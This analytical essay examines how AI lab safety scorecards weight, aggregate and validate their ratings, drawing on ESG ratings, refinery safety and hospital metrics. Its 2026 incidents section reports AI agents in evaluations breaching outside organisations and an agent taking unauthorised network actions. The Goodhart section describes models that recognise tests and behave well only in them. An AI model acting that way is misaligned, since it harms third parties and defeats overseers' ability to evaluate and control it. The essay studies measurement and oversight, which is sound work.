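AI Lab Watch combined its scores with a simple weighted average, which makes it a good case for testing how much the weights matter. In July 2025 its three leading companies had these scores:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
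| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Anthropic scored 44% on risk assessment, which has a weight of 27%, so the category adds 11.9 points to its total. It scored 68% on boosting safety research, which means publishing research and helping outside researchers, and that adds another 9.5 points.

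Stein-Perlman chose the weights according to how important each category currently was for safety and how much the criteria in it could reveal. He called both the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls". A reader might therefore worry that a different judgment would change the result, but most changes to the weights make little difference:

| Method | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
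|---|---|---|---|
| All seven categories, published weights | 27.5% | 21.0% | 17.4% |
| All seven categories, equal weights | 25.6% | 20.1% | 15.4% |
| Scheming, misuse and security only, published weights | 5.4% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Scheming, misuse and security only, equal weights | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.3% |

With equal weights for all seven categories, each total falls by two points or less and the order stays the same. But when only the three categories about preventing harm are counted, Anthropic's score falls from 27.5% to 5.4%, and Google DeepMind moves ahead of it.

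DeepMind's lead of 0.7 points is too small to mean much. The site's scores are in whole percentages, so rounding alone could account for it. The lead also disappears if the three categories have equal weights, or if we use the site's final scores from September 2025, by which time Stein-Perlman had raised Anthropic slightly on scheming and misuse. At the July weights, those final scores give Anthropic 6.4%, DeepMind 6.1% and OpenAI 3.8%.

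The finding that all these scores are low is much firmer. In every version of the calculation, all three companies score below 7% for preventing the harms that the scorecard is mainly about. The categories covering these harms carry 45% of the weight but contribute only 2.4 of Anthropic's 27.5 points.

The three prevention categories have little influence on the ranking, because a category can separate companies only if their scores differ. Scheming prevention has a weight of 21%, but the seven companies on the site all score between 2% and 8%, so it can add at most 1.3 points to the gap between two companies. Boosting safety research has a weight of only 14%, but scores range from 0% to 68%, so it can add up to 9.5 points. For DeepMind to overtake Anthropic in the July total, the three prevention categories would need about 94% of the weight.

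On any scorecard that covers unsettled practices, differences on the clear practices are likely to determine the ranking, even if the grader gives most of the weight to the unsettled ones. Every company scores badly when nobody knows what to do, so scores on the unsettled practices differ little. Scores differ more on clear practices such as publishing research, which some companies do and others don't.

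The scores can still be worth having. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's announcement of the scorecard asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that readers can use the numbers to see where companies differ most, and so where to look. This is a good defence of the table, where a reader can see the 68% next to the 3%, but a weaker defence of the 27% that combines them.

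### Averages and weakest links

An average lets good disclosure make up for poor prevention. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which average to a C+. Because all six domains count equally, raising its information sharing grade from a B+ to an A would lift its overall score about as much as raising its existential safety grade from a D+ to a C. A company could improve its information sharing grade mostly by publishing documents and signing agreements, but to improve its existential safety grade it would have to make real progress on controlling very capable AI.

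Disclosure matters for safety because outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can see. But publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, does not prevent anyone from stealing the model.

A grader who thinks one serious weakness is enough to cause a disaster could use a weakest-link rule, which makes each lab's overall score equal to its lowest score in any area. Suppose a lab faces three independent routes to catastrophe, with chances of 1%, 1% and 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 12%. The lab's worst area matters far more than its average, because halving the largest risk reduces the total to about 7%, while halving one of the small risks leaves it above 11%.

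The rule would change the results considerably:

| Scorecard | Order of the leading companies on the average | Order on the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C, Meta D+ | Anthropic and OpenAI D+, Google DeepMind D, all others F |
| SaferAI's ratings | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% | OpenAI 28%, Anthropic 21%, G42 17%, Meta 15% |
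| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% | Google DeepMind 4%, Anthropic 3%, OpenAI and all others 0% |

On SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic because it has no part as weak as Anthropic's 21% for risk analysis and evaluation.

But the weakest-link rule discards a lot of information. Six of the nine companies in the Index would get an F, including Meta, which the panel thought was much better than Mistral overall. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the subject, because a scorecard with 20 narrow categories will have a lower minimum than one with five broad ones. Unreliable grading makes this worse, since the lowest of several noisy scores is often one that a grader happened to set too low. Some categories, such as whether a company answered a survey, don't represent a route to disaster.

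The rule also works poorly when practices are unsettled. If nobody knows how to prevent scheming, that category will set nearly every company's score, and the scorecard will no longer distinguish a careful lab from a reckless one. This may be a fair description of the danger, but it gives the reckless lab no reason to improve in other categories.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against giving a single overall grade. One reason is that a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for everything else would not deserve praise, though its average would look respectable. Since some readers will probably average the grades anyway, a footnote suggests a formula that penalizes low scores. The formula weights the score for each of the three categories and multiplies the results.

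If an A counts as 5 points, a C as 3, an E as 1 and an F as 0, a framework with two As and an E averages 3.7, while one with three Cs averages 3. When the scores are multiplied instead, the framework with three Cs ranks higher, with 27 to the other's 25, and any framework with an F gets zero. The weights in the footnote don't work as intended, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount and so can't change the ranking. A grader who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to raise that score to a power, for example by squaring it.

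More simply, the Index could cap a company's overall grade at one full letter above its worst domain. On the July 2026 grades, this would lower only Meta, from a D+ to a D, but it would stop a company from reaching a B through disclosure while its existential safety stayed at a D+. Another option is to publish separate totals for prevention and disclosure, which would immediately show the three leaders' weakness on AI Lab Watch without anybody having to decide how much disclosure is worth.

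### Why scorecards disagree

Seven companies appear on at least two of the three scorecards:

| Company | SaferAI's ratings | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | F (0.65) |
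| DeepSeek | – | 1% | F (0.47) |

SaferAI also rates G42 (24%), Amazon (18%), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The Index also rates Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and Mistral (0.33).

The scores aren't comparable, because full marks mean something different on each scorecard. Anthropic's 2.66 is 62% of the highest possible score on the Index, but that doesn't mean the Index's panel thinks nearly twice as well of Anthropic as SaferAI does. The rankings are easier to compare. Anthropic comes first on all three, and xAI comes last among the five companies that all three cover. The rankings conflict most clearly over Meta and Google DeepMind.

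Stelling and colleagues say this conflict arises because SaferAI reads only frameworks, where Meta is more explicit. Meta gives concrete scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent and commits in more detail to monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The AI Safety Index provides a check on this explanation. One of its six domains covers only safety frameworks. That domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the institute's own panel does the grading. DeepMind gets a C there and Meta a C-, a gap of one step. The gap is much wider in information sharing (B- against D+) and risk assessment (C+ against D+). So SaferAI seems right that most of DeepMind's advantage elsewhere comes from things outside the frameworks.

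But even on frameworks, the panel puts DeepMind slightly ahead. The reviewers may have read the same material differently or given more weight to other parts of it. The frameworks have also changed. The Index used evidence up to June 2026, and by then DeepMind had extended its framework to cover misalignment and the internal use of models.

SaferAI's own ranking puts Meta only slightly ahead of DeepMind. Their published scores have exactly the same total across risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, so Meta's whole lead comes from risk governance, where it gets 15% and DeepMind gets 11%. An average criterion carries about 1.5% of the weight, so moving one score from 50% to 25% changes the total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes in DeepMind's favor would reverse the order, and reasonable graders could easily disagree by that much.

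Investors have had a similar problem for decades with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. One reason for the difference is that credit agencies agree that they are measuring the chance that a borrower will default, whereas people disagree about what good ESG performance is. Lab safety lies between the two. Most graders want to know how likely a lab is to cause a catastrophe, but they have no record of catastrophes to check their ratings against.

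The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into differences of scope, measurement and weight. Agencies differ in scope when one covers something another leaves out, such as lobbying. They differ in measurement when they assess the same thing using different indicators. For example, one might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each category should count.

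Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Weight also mattered little in the recalculation of AI Lab Watch, where equal weights moved no company by more than about two points. Dropping four of the seven categories, a change of scope, cut Anthropic's score by four fifths and changed the ranking. But we can't learn much about measurement from this scorecard, because one person, Stein-Perlman, set every score on it.

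AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both grade how openly companies share information, but they rank xAI and Google DeepMind in opposite order. AI Lab Watch gives xAI 28% and DeepMind 13%, while the Index gives xAI a D and DeepMind a B-. The two scorecards use almost the same label but measure different things. AI Lab Watch looks for information about incidents, risks and capabilities, while the Index also gives credit for publishing system prompts, signing voluntary agreements and answering its survey. The editions are a year apart, so the companies may also have changed.

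For the five companies that all three scorecards cover, the scores have correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9, higher than those between ESG ratings. This gives limited reassurance because five companies is a very small sample, even an imprecise scorecard could place Anthropic above xAI, and the scorecards share some of their indicators and evidence.

Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This halo effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, even after they allowed for differences between firms and between categories. Anthropic leads in five of the Index's six domains. It may deserve to, but reviewers who already think of it as the careful company might also score it too generously. The Future of Life Institute could reduce this risk by having different people grade each domain.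 It could also hide company names from reviewers, though most of them would probably recognise Anthropic from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The ESG researchers could estimate how each agency weighted its categories because they had hundreds of firms to compare. Nobody can do the same for the Index because it has 37 indicators and only nine companies. Because its reviewers choose their own weights, a reader who disagrees with a grade can't tell whether the reviewer read the evidence differently or gave more weight to a different indicator. Asking each reviewer to list the two or three indicators that mattered most would answer much of that question.

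A single agreed method would remove much of the disagreement between scorecards. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single method for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for firms to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. Their objection is at least as strong for lab safety. If every scorecard had adopted SaferAI's method, readers would see almost equal scores for Meta and DeepMind and would have no sign that graders who look beyond the frameworks find a large gap between them.

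## Checking whether the proxies track safety

Scorecards can agree with one another and still all be wrong about which lab is safer. Checking whether a score reflects underlying safety therefore requires testing it against something other than another scorecard.

Social scientists have had this problem for decades, because nobody can directly observe ideology or media bias either. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied their methods to fairness in computer systems, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended them to generative AI. They describe seven ways to question a measurement, of which three matter most for lab scorecards:

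- Content validity: the measure covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else.
- Discriminant validity: the measure differs from measures of other things.
- Predictive validity: the measure predicts outcomes that ought to go with the concept.

A restaurant's fridge temperature fails the first test if most poisonings come from unwashed hands. It fails the second if cold fridges mainly show that the restaurant is new and has money. It fails the third if restaurants with cold fridges poison as many people as restaurants with warmer ones.

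Wallach and colleagues write about AI systems, but the same tests apply to the companies that make them. Wallach and colleagues say nobody has a definitive answer to how valid a measure needs to be, though people should demand more evidence when the stakes are high.

### Whether the indicators cover safety

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea, such as mathematical reasoning, to building a test, without first defining the idea and explaining how it shows up in things people can observe. Writing the definition down lets people who know nothing about benchmarks debate it.

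Lab scorecards lack an account of the ways a lab could cause a catastrophe and the practices that would prevent each one. AI Lab Watch comes closest, because it bases its categories on disaster scenarios. The Future of Life Institute explains why each of its 37 indicators matters, but leaves its reviewers to decide how to combine them into a judgment of safety.

An index can omit things that matter or include things that don't. The institute acknowledges that its index may undervalue things like safety culture, because it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence. Whether the index also includes things that don't matter is more debatable. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could run a very careful lab and still think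 the statement is bad policy. But someone who thinks the race between labs is the main danger would see a signature as evidence that the company is willing to stop. More data wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what safety means.

The Index's benchmark results also have gaps in coverage. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.87 out of 1 on HELM Safety, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. HELM Safety is a set of five tests from Stanford that covers sexual content among other risks. Yet the institute's incident record cites researchers who found that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. The benchmark missed this harm because it grades written answers, and the images came from an image generator. The panel gave xAI an F for current harms, so the incident record made up for the gap in the benchmark.

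A score may not measure what its label suggests. Gemini's accuracy on BBQ, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, is listed as 0.00. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias with three answers to each question, so random guessing would score about a third. The zero probably means that the grading software, which looks for an exact match, didn't recognise the format of Gemini's answers. Gemini's listed average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests. With the zero included, it would be 0.70.

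Language models grade those other four tests, and their biases can distort the scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. One of HELM Safety's two judges is OpenAI's GPT-4o. If it gives higher scores to refusals worded like those of OpenAI's models, rerunning the test will inflate those models' scores again.

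### Whether safety benchmarks measure capability

A company's models may do better on a safety benchmark because they are safer, or just because they are more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first put the results of 12 ordinary tests, in areas like mathematics and general knowledge, on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of the tests that best separated the models, which statisticians call the first principal component. It explained about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and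 −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

These are some of the results, with higher benchmark scores always meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Where the AI Safety Index uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% | Within TrustLLM |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | Within TrustLLM |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 77% | Within HELM Safety |
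| HarmBench, attacks written by people | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31% | Within HELM Safety |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −37% | Within HELM Safety |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% | Center for AI Safety dashboard |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | Not used |

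The capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another, so by comparison ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like two more capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability or to the computing power used in training.

It was hard to guess which measures would track capability. Two common ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score measures error, so lower is better, but it falls both when a model is better calibrated and when it simply knows more answers. This makes it a poor way to compare calibration across models.

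Ren and colleagues mainly worry about high positive correlations, because these let a company improve its safety score just by training a bigger model. A strong negative correlation prevents that but is still a problem for discriminant validity. For example, a weak model gets an excellent safety score on WMDP because it knows too little biology to be dangerous. This makes the model safer, but the score doesn't measure how careful the company is.

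The Future of Life Institute uses six benchmarks from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers work. It cites *Safetywashing* to support the benchmarks' "low correlation with general capabilities". But *Safetywashing* tested only one of the six, MACHIAVELLI, and used the game's scores for power-seeking and ethical violations, while the dashboard uses its score for deception. Later evidence supports the claim for another of the six, MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. Its developers reported in 2025 that larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest.

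The dashboard's calibration test is more doubtful, because a model can lower its calibration error just by getting more answers right. The test uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 10% right. Its confidence is off by 80 points. If its successor reports the same confidence but gets 45% right, the gap falls to 45 points, even though the successor is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The low correlation in the 2024 paper came from easier questions. On this exam, Anthropic's model has a calibration error of 28 and Mistral's has 81, and some of that difference could come from accuracy. The institute could check by printing each model's accuracy next to its calibration error.

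The 2024 correlations may also be out of date, since they come from models such as Llama 3. Some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs seem to have measured something other than capability when they were new, but by 2024 they mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the check as training methods change.

All this probably has only a modest effect on the Index's grades. Benchmarks are four of the nine indicators for current harms, and the reviewers didn't treat them as decisive. Alibaba Cloud had the highest HELM Safety score, 0.98, but got a C- in the domain. Seven of the eight companies with TrustLLM results scored between 0.57 and 0.62, so that benchmark could hardly distinguish between them.

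The same question applies to a whole scorecard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Index, and they also have very capable models and plenty of money to spend on writing reports. A scorecard that only measured resources would rank them highly too. But xAI also has strong models and a lot of money, and it got an F overall. The Index therefore measures something besides resources, although we can't tell how much from one company.

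### Refineries and hospitals

Evaluators need data on outcomes to test whether a proxy predicts them. Oil companies and hospitals have plenty of this data, and their experience shows how a sensible safety measure can be misleading.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had mostly judged the safety of its American refineries by how often workers got hurt. The Baker Panel, an independent group that reviewed these refineries after the accident, concluded in 2007 that relying on injury rates had made it much harder for BP to see the risks. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, also found that the low injury rate at Texas City had been misleading.

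Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and other common accidents. A refinery can prevent these with handrails and gloves while its pressure equipment deteriorates. The Board found that the unit that exploded had released flammable material from the same vent stack eight times in the preceding years. These releases were warnings, but BP had not properly investigated them, and releases that hurt nobody don't raise an injury rate.

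The Baker Panel recommended that BP use both lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as fires. A leading indicator measures the state of the defences before anything fails, such as the number of overdue inspections. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, published a standard that arranges such indicators in four tiers. An AI lab could set up something similar:

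| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences | A model in testing breaks into another organisation |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | A model gets out of its test environment but does little harm |
| 3 | A safety system has to act, for example when a relief valve opens | A firewall or monitor has to stop a model during a test |
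| 4 | Routine safety work falls behind, such as inspections | Test environments have gone too long without a check on their isolation |

Companies publish the first two tiers and mainly use the lower tiers internally. Events in the lower tiers are much more common, so a company can learn from them before anybody gets hurt.

Many current measures of AI harm resemble BP's injury rate. It is easy to count how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests, and raising that rate prevents some harm. But a high refusal rate doesn't mean the company is well protected against losing control of a model, which has different causes.

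Hospitals provide a more direct test. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, publishes scores for how often hospitals carry out recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, compared ten of these measures with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, after adjusting for how sick the patients were.

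The scores predicted deaths only weakly. Among heart attack patients, hospitals scoring at the 75th percentile had an in-hospital death rate half a percentage point lower than hospitals at the 25th, and after a year the gap was 1.2 points. For heart failure, the gap was only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Clinical trials have shown that aspirin saves lives. But if nearly every hospital gives it, hospitals will differ little on that measure, and the score leaves out much of what keeps patients alive. So a practice can work even though a score based on it barely predicts which hospital is safer. People who grade AI labs should expect their scores to predict even less, because few of the practices they grade have anything like clinical trials behind them.

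### The incidents of 2026

In summer 2026, the frontier labs began to provide some outcomes of their own. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face that had ended a week earlier. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July. METR investigated and found that the attack happened during a cyber evaluation in which the agents were supposed to be isolated.

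Ten days later, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests. Separately, OpenAI was slow to report access to an Australian government portal.

The July 2026 Index used evidence up to 3 June, so its panel couldn't have considered the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's problems had begun earlier, but the company had not yet disclosed them. Its C+ for risk assessment was therefore based on incomplete evidence. A C in that domain is supposed to mean that a company has "serious harms mostly controlled".

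The indicators can still be compared with the practices that these incidents call into question:

| Practice | Nearest indicator in the July 2026 Index | Nearest part of SaferAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating test environments | Internal monitoring and control, which covers misaligned models in internal use | Containment measures, which cover theft of a model or a model copying itself out |
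| Overseeing contractors who build or run tests | External safety testing, which covers testers' access and independence | Credit for using outside testers and auditors |
| Notifying authorities and victims | Serious incident reporting and government notifications | Disclosure of incidents, under risk governance |

Notification is the best covered of the three. The Index's indicator considers a company's record of reporting incidents as well as its promises, so the next panel could lower OpenAI's score for the delay over the portal. The July edition's evidence already included a related case, in which about a dozen OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI only banned the account, and the user killed eight people eight months later.

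Neither scorecard really covers isolation. Stelling and colleagues define containment as information security that keeps a model from being stolen or from copying itself out. A lab could do that perfectly and still let a model attack someone else's computers during a test, because the attack doesn't require the model's weights to leave the lab. The Index's indicator on internal monitoring is closer, but a company could meet it by watching how staff use its models without checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

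The Index does give credit for practices that make isolation more important. One indicator rewards strong elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do by giving it tools, more attempts and more time to think. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 computers with hacking tools installed, and gave outside researchers versions that refused fewer requests. These are good ways to find out how dangerous a model is, but they also make it more dangerous during the test, so a scorecard that rewards elicitation should also check isolation.

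Contractors are another weak point. For example, the security company Irregular runs cyber evaluations for OpenAI and Meta. The indicator on external testing covers whether testers are free from the lab's influence, which matters for honest results, but not whether the lab has checked the testers' own environments. A company could score well by giving many independent testers generous access to a model, even if one of them fails to contain it.

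The July Index included an early warning about isolation. Alibaba had reported that an agent took unauthorised actions on its network during training, and that its firewall, not its research team, had caught the problem. The panel treated this as an incident and credited Alibaba with handling it properly. On the refinery scale, it would be a tier 3 event, and a grader would then ask whether other companies' test environments had the same weakness.

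It is easy to see after an accident which indicator was missing. Adding an indicator for isolation is sensible, but it wouldn't show that the revised scorecard can predict the next accident, which may have a different cause. To show that, graders would have to write down beforehand which kinds of incident their scores are supposed to predict.

### Why high scorers have more known incidents

The four companies linked to these breaches, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also hold the top four places in the July Index. If four of the nine companies had been picked at random, the chance of picking the top four would have been 1 in 126. On its face, this suggests that the Index ranks less safe companies higher.

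But these companies also have more capable models than most of the others, and a model that can't hack can't break into another company, however badly someone configures its test. They also test more. The Index's panel found that most of the lower-ranked companies had little or no risk assessment to grade. A company that never gives its model hacking tools in a test avoids accidents in such tests without finding out what its customers can do with the model.

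Differences in disclosure make the comparison even harder. Suppose a careful lab runs 1,000 risky tests with a 0.1% chance of a breach in each, and reports every breach. A careless lab runs 50 tests with a 1% chance in each, and reports one breach in ten. On average, the careful lab will have one publicly known breach and the careless lab will have 0.05. The careless lab therefore appears 20 times safer, although each of its tests is ten times as likely to cause a breach.

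Other industries correct for at least the first two of these problems. Werner and Bradlow adjusted for how sick the patients were, and refineries calculate accident rates per hour worked. Labs could report breaches per thousand risky tests, grouped by how capable the model was. Disclosure is harder to correct for, because outsiders can't adjust for incidents they don't know about. Mandatory reporting would help, as would evaluators inside the companies who can see unpublished cases.

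None of this excuses the breaches, because engineers have known for decades how to disconnect a computer from the internet, whereas nobody knows whether interpretability will catch a deceptive model. Some tests do need a connection, and a model that can find unknown software flaws is harder to contain than an ordinary program. But a misconfigured test is mostly a failure to carry out a known practice, so it would be fair to give any company a low mark for one. The incidents can't show, however, that a company with no known breaches deserves a higher mark.

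### What nine companies can show

Even with perfect incident data, nine companies are very few. Suppose a grader ranks them by score and again by how safe they later turn out to be. For each company she takes the difference between its two places, *d*, and squares it. For *n* companies, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With nine companies, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/120. By the usual standard, she can rule out chance only if a correlation that strong, in either direction, would turn up less than 5% of the time when the rankings were unrelated. That requires a correlation of at least 0.7, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 36. A scorecard that was right about most companies but badly wrong about two could easily fall short of 0.7.

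For the eight companies with HELM Safety results, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their HELM Safety and overall Index rankings have a correlation of 0.66, so even this link could be due to chance, although HELM Safety is one of the Index's 37 indicators. For the five companies that all three scorecards cover, only a perfect match between rankings would meet the threshold.

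A grader couldn't reliably detect correlations as weak as those in the hospital study with a sample this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, she would need about 30 companies, and for a correlation of 0.3, about 85. There aren't that many frontier labs, and there probably never will be.

Testing each indicator separately would make the problem worse. If all 37 were useless, about two would still seem to predict incidents at the 5% level by chance. A grader who kept those two and gave them more weight would have a scorecard that matched past incidents but didn't help predict future ones.

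A strong correlation can also come from something other than safety. The correlation between the Index's ranking and whether a company was linked to breaches, as four were and five weren't, is 0.87. A correlation this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but differences in capability, testing and disclosure could explain all of it.

Graders could learn more by comparing test runs than by comparing companies. A single lab may run thousands of tests in a year. If it recorded which isolation measures each test used and how often a model got past them, an evaluator inside the lab could find out within months whether a particular measure worked. The results would give graders some evidence for deciding what deserves full marks, though they wouldn't produce a ranking. They would be useful only if the small failures had the same causes as the disasters people fear, which wasn't true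 of falls and explosions at Texas City. For someone worried about losing control of AI, a model getting out of a test environment is at least the right kind of failure to count, while a chatbot answering a rude question probably isn't.

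## What labs do once the criteria are known

A proxy that tracks safety well can stop doing so once labs know that their scores depend on the proxy. A restaurant owner who learns that the inspector always checks the fridges can raise his score by buying better fridges and leaving a broken sink unrepaired, though his food may be no safer.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower observation, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when somebody tries to use it for control. This can happen for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

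### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it. An investor or government that relies on lab scorecards is in the same position.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is a lab's underlying safety plus a random error, the highest score tends to include a large error in the lab's favor. Suppose labs' underlying safety typically varies by 10 points around an average of 50, and grading errors are just as large. A lab that scores 70 then probably has an underlying safety of about 60, because half of its 20-point lead over the average is likely to be error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with goal-directed systems, suggests that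 this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, since an investor can discount high scores. But discounting only improves her estimate of how safe each lab is, and if all the scores are equally noisy, it doesn't change which lab ranks first.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the range observed so far but not beyond it. Suppose graders score labs by how rarely their models misbehave in tests. Cutting the misbehaviour rate from 20% to 5% is probably real progress if the models can't recognise a test. But a lab that keeps selecting for a lower rate may end up with a model that recognises tests and behaves well only in them, and graders would then learn very little from a rate of 0%.

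In causal Goodhart, the regulator's action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to indicate. Suppose labs publish whistleblowing policies mainly when their staff already speak freely. Publication is then a good sign of an open culture. If the regulator makes every lab publish a policy, labs with frightened staff will publish one too, and publication will no longer indicate an open culture. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly.

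In adversarial Goodhart, people exploit a measure because their goals differ from those of whoever set it. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A scorecard could have the same problem if it gave points for each flaw that outside testers found and the lab fixed before release. A lab could then raise its score by sending the testers an unfinished model with many flaws left in it.

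A lab can also exploit a proxy without any reward from the regulator. Suppose its lawyers draft ten safety frameworks that would all score 75% on a published checklist, and the lab picks the one with the most loopholes. A government that trusts high-scoring frameworks would then trust this one despite its loopholes.

Keeping criteria secret helps mainly against adversarial Goodhart. Noise would still distort a scorecard that no lab had ever read.

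El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. This is worrying for lab scorecards because, even if most scores are only a few points off, a lab with excellent documents and one disastrous hidden practice would rank near the top despite an enormous gap between its score and its actual safety.

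### When effort moves to what graders can see

A lab can become less safe by responding to a scorecard, even if it never cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Rewarding one task changes how people divide their attention among all their tasks. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

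Suppose a lab has 100 units of effort to divide between visible work *v*, such as publishing policies, and hidden work *h*, such as checking that its test environments are properly isolated. Its underlying safety is

safety = √v + 3√h

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The 3 makes hidden work more important, but graders can see only √v.

A lab that cares only about safety divides its effort so that the last unit adds the same amount in either place. This happens when *h* is nine times *v*, so the lab chooses 10 and 90. Now suppose a good score helps the lab hire engineers, and the lab values this at 2√v. It will maximise

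√v + 3√h + 2√v = 3√v + 3√h

Both kinds of work now look equally valuable to the lab, so it chooses 50 and 50.

| Situation | Visible work | Hidden work | What graders see (√v) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorecard | 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Scorecard, same total effort | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 28.3 |
| Scorecard, 125 units in total | 62.5 | 62.5 | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| Scorecard, 150 units in total | 75 | 75 | 8.7 | 34.6 |

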